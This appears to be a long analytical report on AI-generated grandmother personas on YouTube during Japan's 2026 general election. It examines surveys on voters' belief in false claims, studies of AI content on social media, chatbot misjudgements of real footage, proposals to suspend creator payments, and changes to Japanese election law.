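Actors cost more than AI characters. The $26 per video in Chan's job advertisement was many times Lakhani's estimate for an AI-generated post, though the actors probably recorded much longer videos, so the difference per minute may be small. Actors also need time to record. Chan's business was a studio of 97 presenters, editors and scriptwriters, according to Chan's description reported by Semafor, whereas one person could run a grandmother channel.

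The actors may have helped the network avoid AI labels, but YouTube still enforced its spam rules against the network's channels after journalists pointed out the pattern.

Data on who watches such videos is rare, but an internal dashboard from the network showed that the audience for a channel presented by a woman called Victoria Foster was 85% American and 80% male. Four in five viewers were over 55, and most were over 65. The figures for three channels with male presenters, including William's, were almost the same. The choice of presenter apparently had little effect on who watched, which suggests that the subject and YouTube's recommendations mattered more.

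This is some reason to doubt that elderly speakers especially attract elderly viewers. A young man reading the same complaints as the Japanese grandmothers might have drawn a similar audience. However, the American channels all attacked Democrats in much the same style, and none had a presenter as unusual as a furious AI-generated grandmother. The figures also don't measure whether one presenter was more convincing than another.

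### What a grandmother might add

An expert gives viewers a reason to believe claims they can't easily verify, but they can look into the expert's background. Wannenmacher advises people to find out whether a presenter's name, qualifications and previous work appear anywhere outside the channel. An economist with no record of a job or publications should arouse suspicion. But an old woman complaining about politicians claims no qualifications, and it would be normal to find no trace of her online.

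If the AI-generated grandmother has any authority, it would come from her age and apparent frankness. Viewers may assume she has no career to protect and says what she thinks, and she may remind them of someone in their own family. This is inference, since nobody has reported why the channel's maker chose grandmothers.

The maker may just have thought that angry grandmothers were funny. Using a grandmother makes commercial sense even if she persuades nobody, because she still gets views when she makes people laugh, whereas an expert who does so has probably failed.

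The Japanese channel was less suited to creating a false impression of wide agreement than the American and German characters, who were spread over many accounts. Its grandmothers all appeared in one place, so anyone who looked at the channel's page could see that they were connected. Someone who came across two of them separately in a feed might still have taken them for unconnected women.

Experiments are of limited help in judging how much such a speaker adds. In *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, Baake, Schmitt and Metag tested AI presenters of scientific information on 491 people. They varied the presenters' gender and how realistic they looked, then measured trust in the presenters' expertise, integrity and benevolence. Participants trusted the more realistic presenters more, contrary to the "uncanny valley" theory, which predicts that an almost human figure will make people uneasy.

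If the result also holds for political videos in Japan, better software will make AI grandmothers seem more trustworthy, not creepier. But a calm explanation of science is very different from a rant, and people can trust a speaker without changing their vote. The experiment did not vary the presenters' age or test the effect of an AI label.

Viewers can become attached to a character without believing it is real. In *Artificial presence, real-life influence?*, Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues distinguish computer-generated influencers that look like cartoons from those that look almost human. Such characters can produce parasocial interaction, the feeling of a personal relationship with someone on a screen who doesn't know you. A channel that uses the same grandmother in every video could benefit from this, even among viewers who know she is artificial.

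It's also unclear how much a label would weaken her influence. Sadek and Turner found AI labels on most of the YouTube videos in their study, but the channels still gained subscribers, some of whom left comments and questions for the commentators. They may not have noticed the labels or may not have cared. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a synthetic advertisement can affect people emotionally even when they know it is fake. Someone who watches a politician do something bad in a fake video may still feel worse about that politician.

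O'Connor's example applies less directly to the grandmothers, because the videos show an old woman complaining about politicians rather than politicians misbehaving. Her anger could still make viewers angry, but a viewer who learns that she is artificial loses the main reason to care what she thinks.

An experiment could test this with Japanese voters. Researchers would have an old woman, a young woman and a faceless voice deliver the same complaint, put a clear AI label on half of the videos, and ask viewers their opinion of the parties before and after watching. If the grandmother changed more minds than the others only when unlabeled, her influence would depend on viewers believing she was real. If all the versions worked equally well, the words would matter more than the speaker, and the invented grandmother would mainly serve to get people to stop scrolling and watch.

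## Whether voters were misled: two surveys and a count of posts

Nobody has run such an experiment with the grandmother videos or published a survey of their viewers. The evidence on whether voters were misled comes from two surveys about false claims and a study of posts on other platforms, and the headline figures from all three are easy to misread.

### Where the 51.5% comes from

Right after discussing the grandmother channel, The Decoder reports that 51.5% of respondents in a survey believed fake news to be true, a figure it attributes to Shinichi Yamaguchi, a professor at the International University of Japan. A reader could easily conclude that half of Japan's voters had fallen for videos like the channel's.

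The figure comes from a study done two years before the election, *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (2024), by GLOCOM, a research centre at Yamaguchi's university. Between 1 and 5 February 2024, the study surveyed 20,000 people aged 15 to 69. It then selected 3,700 who had come across at least one of 15 false claims and 1,300 who had come across none, and questioned these 5,000 in more detail.

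The claims had spread in Japan in 2022 and 2023. They included claims that the government of Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, would tax scholarships and unemployment benefits, that saunas kill 17,000 people a year, and that a Philippine court had issued an arrest warrant for Bill Gates over vaccine deaths. Participants judged whether the claims were true, not whether a speaker existed.

The 51.5% also covers only people who had come across the claims. For each claim, the researchers calculated the share of those people who believed it. They then averaged the shares, giving more weight to better-known claims, so someone who had heard five claims counts five times. If 450 of the 900 people who had heard one claim believed it, and 90 of the 100 who had heard another believed that one, the weighted average would be 540 out of 1,000, or 54%, while the simple average of the two rates would be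 70%.

Only 37% of people had come across any of the 15 claims, so at most 37% of the public could have come across one and believed it. Among those who had come across a claim, 14.5% thought it was wrong and about a third were undecided.

Belief hardly varied with age, but the survey included no one over 69, so it doesn't show how the oldest voters would respond to someone who looks their own age. People who checked information by reading other users' comments and reactions were less likely to notice that a claim was false. If the same is true for synthetic personas, reading the comments under a grandmother video would be a poor way to check whether she is real.

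Yamaguchi's slides on the internal affairs ministry's website describe the research as part of a project with Google Japan. Google owns YouTube and so has an interest in the findings, though they are unflattering to internet companies.

Later surveys produced similar figures. The science journalist 小岩井 (2025) reports that 47.7% of respondents in the ministry's 2025 survey believed the false claims they had met. 総務省's *ICTリテラシー実態調査* (2026), which surveyed 5,640 people in May 2026, found that respondents judged the claims "correct" or "probably correct" in 48.4% of cases and "wrong" or "probably wrong" in 21.1%, and were undecided in the rest. Yamaguchi was one of two academics who assisted with the 2026 survey.

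The rate two years before the election was therefore about the same as the rate three months after it. The two surveys used different claims, so this isn't evidence that the campaign had no effect. None of the seven false claims in the 2026 survey was about the election. One was that 98% of prisoners in Sweden are immigrants.

### What voters believed during the campaign

Morihiro Ogasawara, a professor at Toyo University, surveyed voters online about the election from the night of the vote, 8 February, to 10 February. The survey received 1,793 valid responses from voters aged 18 to 79, according to Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026). Of these respondents, 921 (51%) had seen or heard at least one of five false claims.

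The best-known claim was that apartment prices had risen because foreigners were buying as an investment. About a quarter of all respondents had come across it, and 89.6% of those believed it. About 73% believed a quotation falsely attributed to Tetsuo Saito, the opposition co-leader, saying that some things are more important than people. About the same share believed that abolishing the Children and Families Agency would free up money for tax cuts.

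News reports gave different overall figures for the share of people who believed the false information they encountered. Jiji Press put it at about 80%, while an English-language news item of 21 February 2026, reproduced on a Japanese language-learning site, put it at more than 65%. Both could be true, but "more than 65%" would be an odd way to describe 80%.

Most likely, 80% is the overall rate and 65% is the lowest rate for any of the five claims, so of the people who had seen a given claim, more than 65% believed it. This fits the three rates Jiji Press published, which are all above 65%, but it is still an inference.

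If the 80% refers to people, about 737 of the 921 were misled, or 41% of everyone who gave a valid response. That is still a lot of voters, but it is about half the 80% of the electorate that a reader might take the headline to mean.

The gap between Ogasawara's 80% and Yamaguchi's 51.5% may come mostly from the surveys' answer options rather than the election. In Yamaguchi's 2024 study, about a third of judgements were neither "true" nor "false", and 78% of the rest were wrong (51.5 ÷ 66). If Ogasawara's questionnaire gave people less opportunity to say they were unsure, that could explain most of the gap, but Jiji Press doesn't describe its answer options.

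Memory may also have raised the rate. People who dismissed a claim in late January might have forgotten it by 8 February, while those who believed it were more likely to remember it. The survey would then miss some of the people who weren't fooled. And those who believed the claim about foreign buyers may already have held that opinion long before the campaign, in which case the falsehood only confirmed it.

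Surprisingly, more people in Ogasawara's survey said they had encountered the false information on television (32.7%) than on news websites and apps (22.7%) or social media (20.0%). Those who had seen it on television were also the most likely to believe it (84.9%), followed by those who had heard it from friends and family (82.4%) and those who had read it on news websites and apps (80.3%). The rate for social media was presumably lower, since it isn't among the top three.

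This doesn't mean broadcasters made the claims up. Ogasawara thinks candidates made some of them in speeches and posts that went out unverified. Some viewers of a television report about a fact-check could also remember the claim and forget the correction, and Ogasawara called for broadcasters to take care when reporting such results.

By contrast, another survey, Chuo University's *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響* (2026), found that people who watched television news tended to be better at judging false information, and that young people who relied on the internet were more likely to encounter it. Both surveys' findings could be true, since regular viewers may be well informed in general and still believe a false statement when a party leader makes it on the evening news.

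The Toyo survey is relevant to the grandmother videos mainly as a warning against blaming everything on AI, since politicians' statements and ordinary conversation can spread a false claim widely without a synthetic persona. But its social media figure doesn't separate YouTube from other services, and none of the four claims described in the press involves an invented speaker. A viewer could reject all five claims and still believe that an AI grandmother was a real woman.

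### What a count of 3.5 million items can detect

GMO Brand Security and NABLAS studied social media posts rather than voters' beliefs. From 27 January to 7 February, they used 1,391 search terms, such as the names of parties and candidates, to collect 3,518,661 items from X, TikTok and Facebook. They found no marked increase in AI fakes, but reported that the share of AI-generated images and videos rose by as much as 1.46 times.

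The second result is weaker evidence against the first than it seems, because of how it was calculated. For each platform, the researchers took the daily share of items with a visible watermark from 28 January to 7 February, then searched the 55 possible pairs of dates for the pair between which the share had grown most.

Picking the largest of 55 changes will produce an increase even if there is no trend. To use invented figures, a share of 0.80% on a Thursday and 1.17% the following Monday would give a ratio of 1.46, even if the share fell back on Tuesday. The ratio also doesn't show how common AI material was, because a rise from 10% to 14.6% would produce the same number.

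The 3.5 million items include reposts, so one AI clip that thousands of people reposted could raise the daily share without anyone making a second clip. The study found that posts with AI images or video spread more easily on X and Facebook, which makes this more likely. Some of the visible watermarks it detected belonged to news organisations, production companies or individuals. If these entered the calculation, television clips could account for part of the rise.

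The study found no marked increase in AI fakes, but its data collection began on the first official day of campaigning, so it had no earlier period for comparison. If AI fakes were already common that day and stayed common, the study would have found no increase. This is one reason the finding doesn't contradict the fact-checkers' count, in which suspected AI cases rose from one in the 2025 election to sixteen in 2026.

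The researchers also couldn't identify all the AI material they had collected. The platforms' re-encoding had removed so much metadata that a real phone recording and an AI-generated video could both arrive with no record of their origin, so missing metadata didn't indicate whether a video was real or AI-generated.

Software can't reliably judge the picture itself, so somebody has to read the accompanying text and comments and look at how the post spread, usually after many people have seen it. Some AI clips have no visible watermark, and users can crop one out, so the count of watermarked items is only a minimum for AI items overall.

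GMOブランドセキュリティ (GMO Brand Security) has a commercial interest in the subject. According to its English summary, *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election*, the company sells protection for brands, internet domains and intellectual property. Its recommendations include wider use of official badges that show who runs an account, which is close to its own business. But because the company profits from fear of fakes, it had little to gain from reporting that they hadn't noticeably increased, which makes that finding somewhat more believable.

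Even if the study had included YouTube, it might not have found the grandmother videos. A search for party and candidate names could miss a video whose title was just a general complaint about politicians, and the watermark count could miss one made with a tool that adds no watermark.

### Real crowds that people took for AI

According to the news item of 21 February, one of the five false claims in the Toyo survey was that AI had generated footage of crowds listening to opposition candidates. The footage was real. If more than 65% of the people who had heard each claim believed it, then most of those who heard this one wrongly dismissed real footage as fake.

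This may be the same rally footage that X's chatbot Grok wrongly flagged, but The Decoder doesn't name the candidate. In either case, people were misled because they were suspicious of AI.

Asking Grok takes almost no effort. A user includes "@Grok" in a question on X, and the chatbot replies, as Asia News Network's *Voters using AI to choose candidates in Japan’s upcoming general election* describes. Other people can read the reply under the post and repeat it. Proving that the crowd was at the rally takes longer, because the candidate may have to produce the original file, which should still have its metadata, or find recordings that other people made there.

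The liar's dividend arises because calling footage fake takes less effort than proving it real. A rival can dismiss genuine footage of a large crowd as AI-made without explaining how anyone made it, and a chatbot's answer makes the accusation look like the result of a technical check. The campaign may be over before the candidate can disprove it.

Each popular AI video makes such an accusation a little easier to believe. The grandmother channel could have had this effect even if every viewer knew the women were artificial, because it would have shown them how easily someone can invent a person. No one has measured how large the effect was.

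Grok made a similar error in March 2026, after Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumours that he was dead or injured. Grok's answers reportedly described the video as AI-generated, which added to the doubts, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. Reuters confirmed the video's location and date.

Chatbots also mistake AI-generated content for real content. From February 2026, Full Fact regularly asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims it was checking, and some answers described AI-generated political banners as real. A viewer who asked a chatbot about an AI grandmother could therefore be told confidently that she was real or that she was AI-generated, and strangers could believe that a real old woman who posted a complaint about politicians was AI-generated.

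People's confidence in their own judgement isn't a much better guide to whether they were misled. In the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications survey, respondents said whether they thought deepfakes would fool them. Of those who firmly said no, 61.5% got every question wrong in a test of how well they understood online information, compared with 39.5% of all respondents. The test didn't include any deepfakes, and some of these people may have clicked through the questionnaire without reading it. Still, asking viewers whether the grandmothers had fooled them would probably miss many of those who had been fooled.

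### Whether anyone measured an effect on votes

Neither the surveys nor the count of posts measured an effect on votes. Yamaguchi's and Ogasawara's figures show what people believed, and the GMOブランドセキュリティ figures show what circulated. Someone can believe a false claim about apartment prices and still vote for the same party as before.

Research on another Japanese election comes closer to showing whether voters were misled. The October 2025 election for governor of Miyagi, in the north-east, involved a great deal of false information and personal attacks. *Efforts to Examine Misinformation and Disinformation Circulated during the Miyagi Gubernatorial Election* (Yamamoto, 2026) reports that more than 70% of voters came across a set of claims known as the "14 Misdeeds". Nearly half of those voters said the claims had affected their vote.

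That is a large share, but it is based on people's own accounts of why they voted the way they did. Those affected could have switched candidates, become more determined to support the same one, or decided to vote at all. Some may have turned against whoever was spreading the claims. The attacks also concerned a single local contest, whereas the grandmothers complained about politics in a national election with hundreds of candidates.

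Experiments give some reason to think that false political claims can change minds. Earlier work by Yamaguchi, cited by GLOCOM, suggests that such claims most easily sway people who support a politician or party only weakly. Yamaguchi's slides also mention an experiment with two real political falsehoods. Weak supporters are the voters a campaign would most like to reach, but a general rant may not give them a new reason to change sides the way a specific accusation does.

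An AI label might not have made much difference to how viewers judged the videos. For *生成AI時代における偽誤情報流通と認知特性の解明に関する研究・調査* (2026), researchers at the University of Tokyo (東京大学大学院情報学環) compared prominent warning messages on videos with the discreet AI labels that platforms mostly use. The 5,443 participants, from Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India, rated each video's accuracy on a seven-point scale. The discreet labels did little to make people more cautious. The ratings don't show how participants would have voted.

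Without a direct measurement, simple arithmetic can indicate what size of effect is plausible. Suppose the channel's nearly six million views came from 1.5 million eligible voters, and 1% of them changed their vote because of the videos. That would be 15,000 votes, or about 52 in each of the 289 single-seat constituencies if the viewers were spread evenly. If 10% changed their vote, it would be about 520 per constituency. Both percentages are guesses, and the calculation assumes that everyone switched in the same direction, although the grandmothers' targets are unknown. Even 520 votes would have changed the winner only in very close races.

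## The proposal to stop payments during elections, and Japanese law

Platforms pay for views, which gives people a reason to make videos like the grandmothers' rants even if the videos change few votes. Shinichi Yamaguchi, the professor behind the 51.5% figure, called on social media companies to monitor misinformation more closely and to consider suspending payments to users who spread sensational information, especially during election periods. Business & Human Rights Centre summarises the proposal without naming him, and The Decoder identifies him as its author.

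Neither summary explains who would judge the videos, what counts as sensational or when payments would resume. The designs below are possible ways to carry out the proposal and shouldn't be attributed to Yamaguchi.

### How a suspension could work

The platforms are the obvious candidates to decide, because they hold the payment records and already choose which channels can earn money. A government could also decide, but officials would then be judging political speech during an election that could remove their ministers. Yoshimasa Hayashi, then internal affairs minister, said in a September 2026 interview with Toyo Keizai Online that the government cannot step in and declare something misinformation. Fact-checkers could advise the platforms, but they examined fewer than a hundred claims in a campaign with about 90,000 videos.

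Choosing the videos is harder. A true report about a bribery scandal can be sensational, while an invented expert can mislead people very calmly. A platform could replace "sensational" with one of three simpler tests:

- The video is about the election.
- Fact-checkers have rated a claim in it false.
- It contains realistic AI-generated people and has no AI label.

Suspending payments on every election video would be simple and politically neutral, but it would also take income from careful reporting. A rule about false claims would miss most rants because they are mainly opinion. The third test suits synthetic personas best because a platform could apply it without judging the political opinions in a video. The platform would still have to detect AI-generated videos, and YouTube labelled only about half of the AI material in Indicator's test.

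The effect would also depend on how long the suspension lasted. The former civil servant who earned ¥500,000 in two weeks from political videos would have lost about ¥430,000 if YouTube had stopped paying for 12 of those 14 days. A channel that earns the same amount every day of the year would lose only about 3% of its annual income from the same suspension. It could also keep the subscribers it gained during the campaign and earn money from them afterwards.

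A 12-day suspension is easy to define for a national election, but Japan also holds local elections throughout the year. If a platform stopped payments nationwide whenever any town was voting, the suspension would hardly ever end. If it stopped them only for videos about a particular election, it would have to work out which election each video was about, and a general complaint about politicians might not be about any of them.

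Finally, the platform could withhold the money for good or delay it. YouTube works out Shorts income monthly, so it could hold back income earned during the campaign, review the videos after the vote and pay everyone who had followed the rules. A delay would protect a journalist whose channel an automated system had flagged by mistake. It would also discourage fewer people, because anyone confident of passing the review could carry on as before.

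If YouTube stopped paying the makers but left the advertisements running, it might keep all the income and so profit from the suspension. It could avoid this by removing the advertisements or sharing the money among other creators.

### Who would carry on without the money

A suspension would work best against people like the young man who generated anti-Chinese videos from finished scripts and said he had no particular ideology. His client would have had less reason to order election videos if they earned nothing. But someone who only wants views could switch to celebrity gossip for two weeks and return to politics after the vote. Some channels also have income that a platform can't stop, such as donations through an outside website.

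People who make videos to win votes don't need advertising income, so it matters who is behind a video. The best-known Japanese dispute about this involves the prime minister.

In parliament on 8 May, Takaichi denied Shukan Bunshun's allegation that the prime minister's camp had made videos attacking rivals, including Defence Minister Koizumi and Okada of the Centrist Reform Alliance. According to Jiji Press, Takaichi said staff had assured the prime minister that they had not shared negative information or videos about other candidates.

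On 17 July, *Gerra zikin digitala oldarka Japoniako politikan* (Solano, 2026), an article in the Basque newspaper Berria, described an investigation that blamed people around Takaichi for an anonymous campaign against party leaders. The investigation may be the magazine's own. According to Solano, the investigation had started Japan's first debate about disinformation in elections. No court ruling or official finding on the allegation has been reported.

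No known source links the allegation to the grandmother videos, and Jiji Press's account of the alleged smear videos mentions neither AI nor invented speakers.

The allegation is still a useful test of Yamaguchi's proposal. If it were true, the people responsible would have wanted to damage rivals, and losing a few hundred thousand yen from YouTube would hardly have stopped them. Voters would also have had good reason to want to know that a candidate's staff had made the videos. They might assume that an anonymous video attacking Okada came from an annoyed citizen, but would probably treat it more like an advertisement if they knew that a rival's office had made it.

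### The free-speech objection

Stopping payments for a video restricts speech less than deleting it, because the video stays online. But some people can afford to report on politics only because of this income. An independent journalist who spends a week checking a candidate's accounts needs the money more than a channel that generates ten rants in an afternoon. A journalist who expected YouTube to call the findings sensational would be safest publishing after the election, when voters could no longer use them.

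Supporters of a suspension can reply that nobody has a right to a share of YouTube's advertising income, and that YouTube already denies it to many channels. This is a good answer if the company acts on its own and applies the same rule to everyone, but it is weaker if the government recommends the measure, because a company may follow official advice to avoid trouble even when the law doesn't require it.

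Even a neutral rule can affect one side much more than the other. *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか* (Furuta, 2026), a newsletter by the editor of the Japan Fact-check Center, gives figures from the Okinawa governor's election of September 2026. YouTube users posted 7,819 videos about the election between the start of the campaign and the close of voting, with about 183 million views. Of the 100 most-viewed videos, 60 were negative about Denny Tamaki, none were positive about him, and none were negative about the other main candidate, Genta Koja.

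If YouTube had suspended payments for hostile or sensational videos, Tamaki's critics would have lost far more income than Koja's critics. Koja's supporters could have called this political bias, and Tamaki's supporters could have replied that the attacks were already one-sided. A rule against paying for videos that show AI-generated people without a label would be easier to defend, though it might also affect the two sides unequally.

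The candidates' official accounts drew only about 1.5% of the views in Okinawa. The rest went to other accounts, which would include any run by news organisations, commentators, supporters and people seeking advertising income. Suspending payments for all election videos would therefore fall almost entirely on people who weren't running for office, some of whom had done nothing wrong.

Furuta thinks the fear of discouraging legitimate speech has some merit, but that the situation will clearly get worse if nobody acts. Delaying payments on a narrow category of videos seems the best compromise. It would do little to stop determined campaigners, but an honest video maker affected by mistake would be paid late rather than lose the income.

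### What the law required in February 2026

Japan's Public Offices Election Act already regulated online campaigning when the grandmother videos appeared. Anyone aged 18 or over could campaign on websites and social media from the day candidates registered until the day before the vote, but they had to show contact details, such as an email address. The online newspaper 日本時事新聞 sets out these rules and the penalties in *一般の有権者もメールで選挙運動が可能に 改正公選法、2027年3月1日施行* (2026), which compares the law before and after its recent amendment.

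The contact rule is of limited use against anonymous channels. Viewers can complain to an email address, but the address doesn't have to reveal the maker's name.

The rule also covers only certain videos. Fukui Prefecture's election guide defines election campaigning as approaching voters, directly or indirectly, to win votes for a particular candidate in a particular election. A video in which an AI grandmother tells viewers to elect her local LDP candidate would meet that definition, but one in which she complains that all politicians are useless probably wouldn't. Similar contact rules apply to online material meant to stop a candidate from winning, but a general rant isn't aimed at any one candidate.

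The law is much stricter about lies. Someone who publishes a false statement about a candidate to prevent that person's election can face up to four years in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million. This applies whether the video's maker speaks the words or has an AI-generated woman say them. Under another provision, internet users only had to make an effort not to harm the fairness of elections, for instance through malicious abuse of candidates.

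The Act also bars ordinary people from running paid online advertisements that name a candidate or party. The grandmother channel's operator could not lawfully have paid to promote a video that named one. But the ban applies to people who pay for advertising, so it apparently doesn't stop a video maker from receiving a share of the advertising income.

The second relevant law, the Information Distribution Platform Act, covers how companies handle harmful posts. It has special rules for candidates who complain that a post damages their reputation. An industry guide to these rules, revised in June 2025, explains that the person who wrote the post may sue the platform for damages if it removes the post, and the candidate may sue if it leaves the post up.

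This procedure requires a candidate whose reputation has suffered, so nobody could have used it against a grandmother who insulted no one in particular. In February 2026, the Public Offices Election Act did not require labels on AI-generated people. An invented speaker who defamed nobody and supported no candidate was therefore largely outside both laws.

### The amendment passed in July

Government and opposition parties agreed on a bill on 23 June 2026, J-CAST ニュース reported. Six parties submitted it the next day: the LDP, the Centrist Reform Alliance, the Japan Innovation Party, the Democratic Party for the People, Sanseito and Team Mirai. A lower house committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to the Communist Party newspaper Akahata. It became law on 13 July and takes effect on 1 March 2027.

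The law's official outline lists three changes that matter for AI videos. Anyone who distributes campaign material online, or material against a candidate during the election, must label pictures or video that AI created or altered. Internet users must not harm the fairness of an election by publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates. Large platforms must take measures to reduce the harm from false information and other material that could make an election unfair.

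The labelling rule doesn't apply to minor alterations, or to images that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage. A cartoonish grandmother would be exempt, and the maker of a realistic one could argue that the joke was obvious. The rule also covers only pictures and video, so it may not apply to a synthetic voice over a genuine photograph.

日本時事新聞 found no penalty in the amended law for leaving out the label. The law also does not specify what the label should look like, as experts on a ministry study group pointed out. A Japanese video maker could presumably put a few small words in a corner and argue that this met the requirement. Utah, by contrast, prescribes the wording and requires information about the file's origin.

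The amendment makes little difference to a general rant:

| What the AI grandmother does | Rules in February 2026 | Rules from 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Complains about politicians in general | Probably none specific to elections | Probably no duty to label, but a platform may act |
| Asks for votes for or against a named candidate | Contact details | Contact details, and an AI label if she looks real |
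| Lies about a candidate to stop that person winning | Possible prison term or fine | The same, and an AI label if she looks real |

In June, J-CAST ニュース described the bill as having essentially no penalties and leaving matters to the companies. Kazunori Kawamura, a Takushoku University professor who sits on a ministry study group, told the site that election boards, police and companies need a framework for working together. He worries that people outside a constituency can now interfere in its election through social media. An election board could tell a platform which claims about polling stations are wrong, and police could investigate possible crimes, but this work would have little bearing on videos of AI-generated grandmothers giving political opinions.

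The first big test is likely to be the nationwide local elections of April 2027. The government submitted a bill in October to schedule them for 11 and 25 April, with about 1,000 contests.

### Stopping payments becomes an official recommendation

On 23 October 2026, the internal affairs ministry published a draft guideline on how large platforms should carry out their new duty. *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集* (春夏冬, 2026) lists nine groups of recommended measures. One group concerns payments and includes something close to Yamaguchi's proposal.

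The ministry recommends that platforms strictly review applicants for payment, show viewers which posters earn money, reconsider payments linked to view counts, and stop payments where appropriate. It wants to reduce the financial incentive to post or spread information that could harm the fairness of an election. This differs from Yamaguchi's wording, since a video can be sensational without making an election less fair.

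Telling viewers which channels earn advertising income is a milder measure than stopping the payments. A viewer who saw "this channel earns advertising income" under a grandmother's rant might guess that she was created to attract views. But the same notice would appear under a serious journalist's report, so it would help viewers less if most popular channels carried it.

Two of the other recommendations would give viewers more information about an invented speaker. Platforms could detect AI material that may harm an election's fairness and add a warning even if the uploader hadn't labelled it. They could also show whether an account holder had verified their identity and which country or region the account was in. A country label might have exposed the Dutch operators of the Canadian channels much earlier, unless they had disguised their location. It would not reveal a domestic campaign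 that used an assistant's verified account.

The companies decide which of these measures to take, if any. Ichiro Aisawa, an LDP lawmaker who helped submit the bill, told parliament that the choice was left to them out of maximum regard for freedom of expression, and that it would not lead to official sanctions or penalties. The draft contains no request for platforms to delete particular posts, and it includes a warning against deleting posts when another measure would do.

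The ministry also avoided listing harmful content because it feared that companies might treat a list as a request and delete too much. That concern is reasonable, but without a list, YouTube has to decide whether a synthetic persona with ordinary opinions could harm an election's fairness. Presenting a fictional woman as a voter arguably distorts the facts, but one could equally argue that the law is about false claims and that the grandmother made none.

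Platforms that act should publish their criteria in advance, tell the people affected what they did and why, and not discriminate against particular opinions without good reason. These safeguards address part of the free-speech objection, but a video maker who receives a notice in the middle of a 12-day campaign may still be waiting for an answer on election day.

The only penalties concern reporting. Each large platform must publish a yearly report on its measures and their results. A platform that fails to do so and then disobeys a correction order can be fined up to ¥100 million. A platform could therefore keep paying everyone without being fined, as long as it reported this truthfully.

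The duty applies to companies that the ministry has designated as large platforms. 春夏冬 counts nine, including TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube. INTERNET Watch's *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加、誹謗中傷への迅速な対応など求める* (2026) reports that the ministry added four more on 31 August, which is probably why Furuta counts 13.

Furuta considers the draft sensible but doubts that anyone outside the companies could tell whether it worked. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to follow posts, in August 2024, and X now charges high prices for data. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain platform data, but Japan has no equivalent. The Okinawa figures exist because six local newspapers worked with Yuya Shibuya, a University of Tokyo researcher, and reporters divided up the 100 most-viewed videos and watched them.

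To find out whether a suspension had worked, researchers would need to know which channels lost income and when, and whether they then posted fewer political videos than similar channels that were still being paid. Only the platforms have the payment data. A yearly report giving only the number of suspended channels would not be enough, because some might have stopped posting anyway and others might have carried on unpaid.

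Public comments on the draft closed on 24 November, and the ministry plans to put the guideline into effect on 1 March along with the law. Neither YouTube nor TikTok is known to have promised to suspend payments during Japanese elections.

### Candidates favour limits on payments, and the public is worried

On 7 February, the day before the vote, the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper reported that 53% of election candidates who responded to its survey favoured stricter rules on false information on social media during elections. A podcast episode, *#108 選挙とSNS 衆院選2026振り返り* (2026), includes a reading of the article.

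Support was up from 45% among candidates in the 2025 upper house election. It varied by party, at 80% in the Centrist Reform Alliance, 70% in the Japan Innovation Party and 63% in the LDP. Most candidates from Sanseito and the left-wing party Reiwa Shinsengumi opposed stricter rules.

Regulating payments was more popular, with 68% in favour and 17% against. Most of that support was fairly mild, since 26% clearly agreed and 42% leaned that way. "Regulating" could mean anything from a notice on the channel to a complete suspension.

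Candidates have their own interest in stricter rules, which could reduce the number of videos attacking them. Parties that depend on online supporters could lose from the same rules. Sanseito's candidates also mostly opposed regulating payments, yet the party helped to submit the July bill, perhaps because the bill left the measures to the companies.

Evidence on the public's view is less specific. In October 2026, another Yomiuri survey found that 91% of people feared manipulation by AI-made false information, according to *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026). A year earlier, 91% of people in a survey by the newspaper were worried that false information on social media could influence election results, according to *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (Asia News Network,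 2025). Because the questions differed, the matching figures don't show that concern about AI stayed the same.

In the 2025 survey, 82% also had high expectations of news organisations checking election claims on social media. Neither 91% figure measures support for suspending payments, and someone can fear AI fakes without trusting YouTube to decide which political channels lose their income.

### Invented faces on candidates' posters

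A city council by-election on 15 November 2026 in Amagasaki, in western Japan, showed another gap in the rules. At least four of the 12 candidates used posters with AI-generated faces, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*. An election official who had met one of these candidates said the man on the poster looked completely different.

The election board had no legal grounds to order the posters removed. During the 2024 Tokyo governor's election, people filled poster boards with sexual images and other unrelated material. Lawmakers then required posters to show the candidate's name clearly and banned content that defames others or offends public morals, but they did not require posters to show the candidate's own face.

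Unlike the grandmother videos, these posters had real candidates behind the invented faces. Money was again a possible motive. Candidates who met the conditions could claim up to about ¥610,000 in public funds for posters, and some people suspected that this was the purpose, though nobody has established it. Stopping YouTube payments would not affect such a scheme.

The new labelling rule won't close the gap either, because it covers only material distributed online. From March 2027, a candidate who posts a realistic AI portrait on social media as campaign material will have to label it, but can put the same picture on a poster board without a label.
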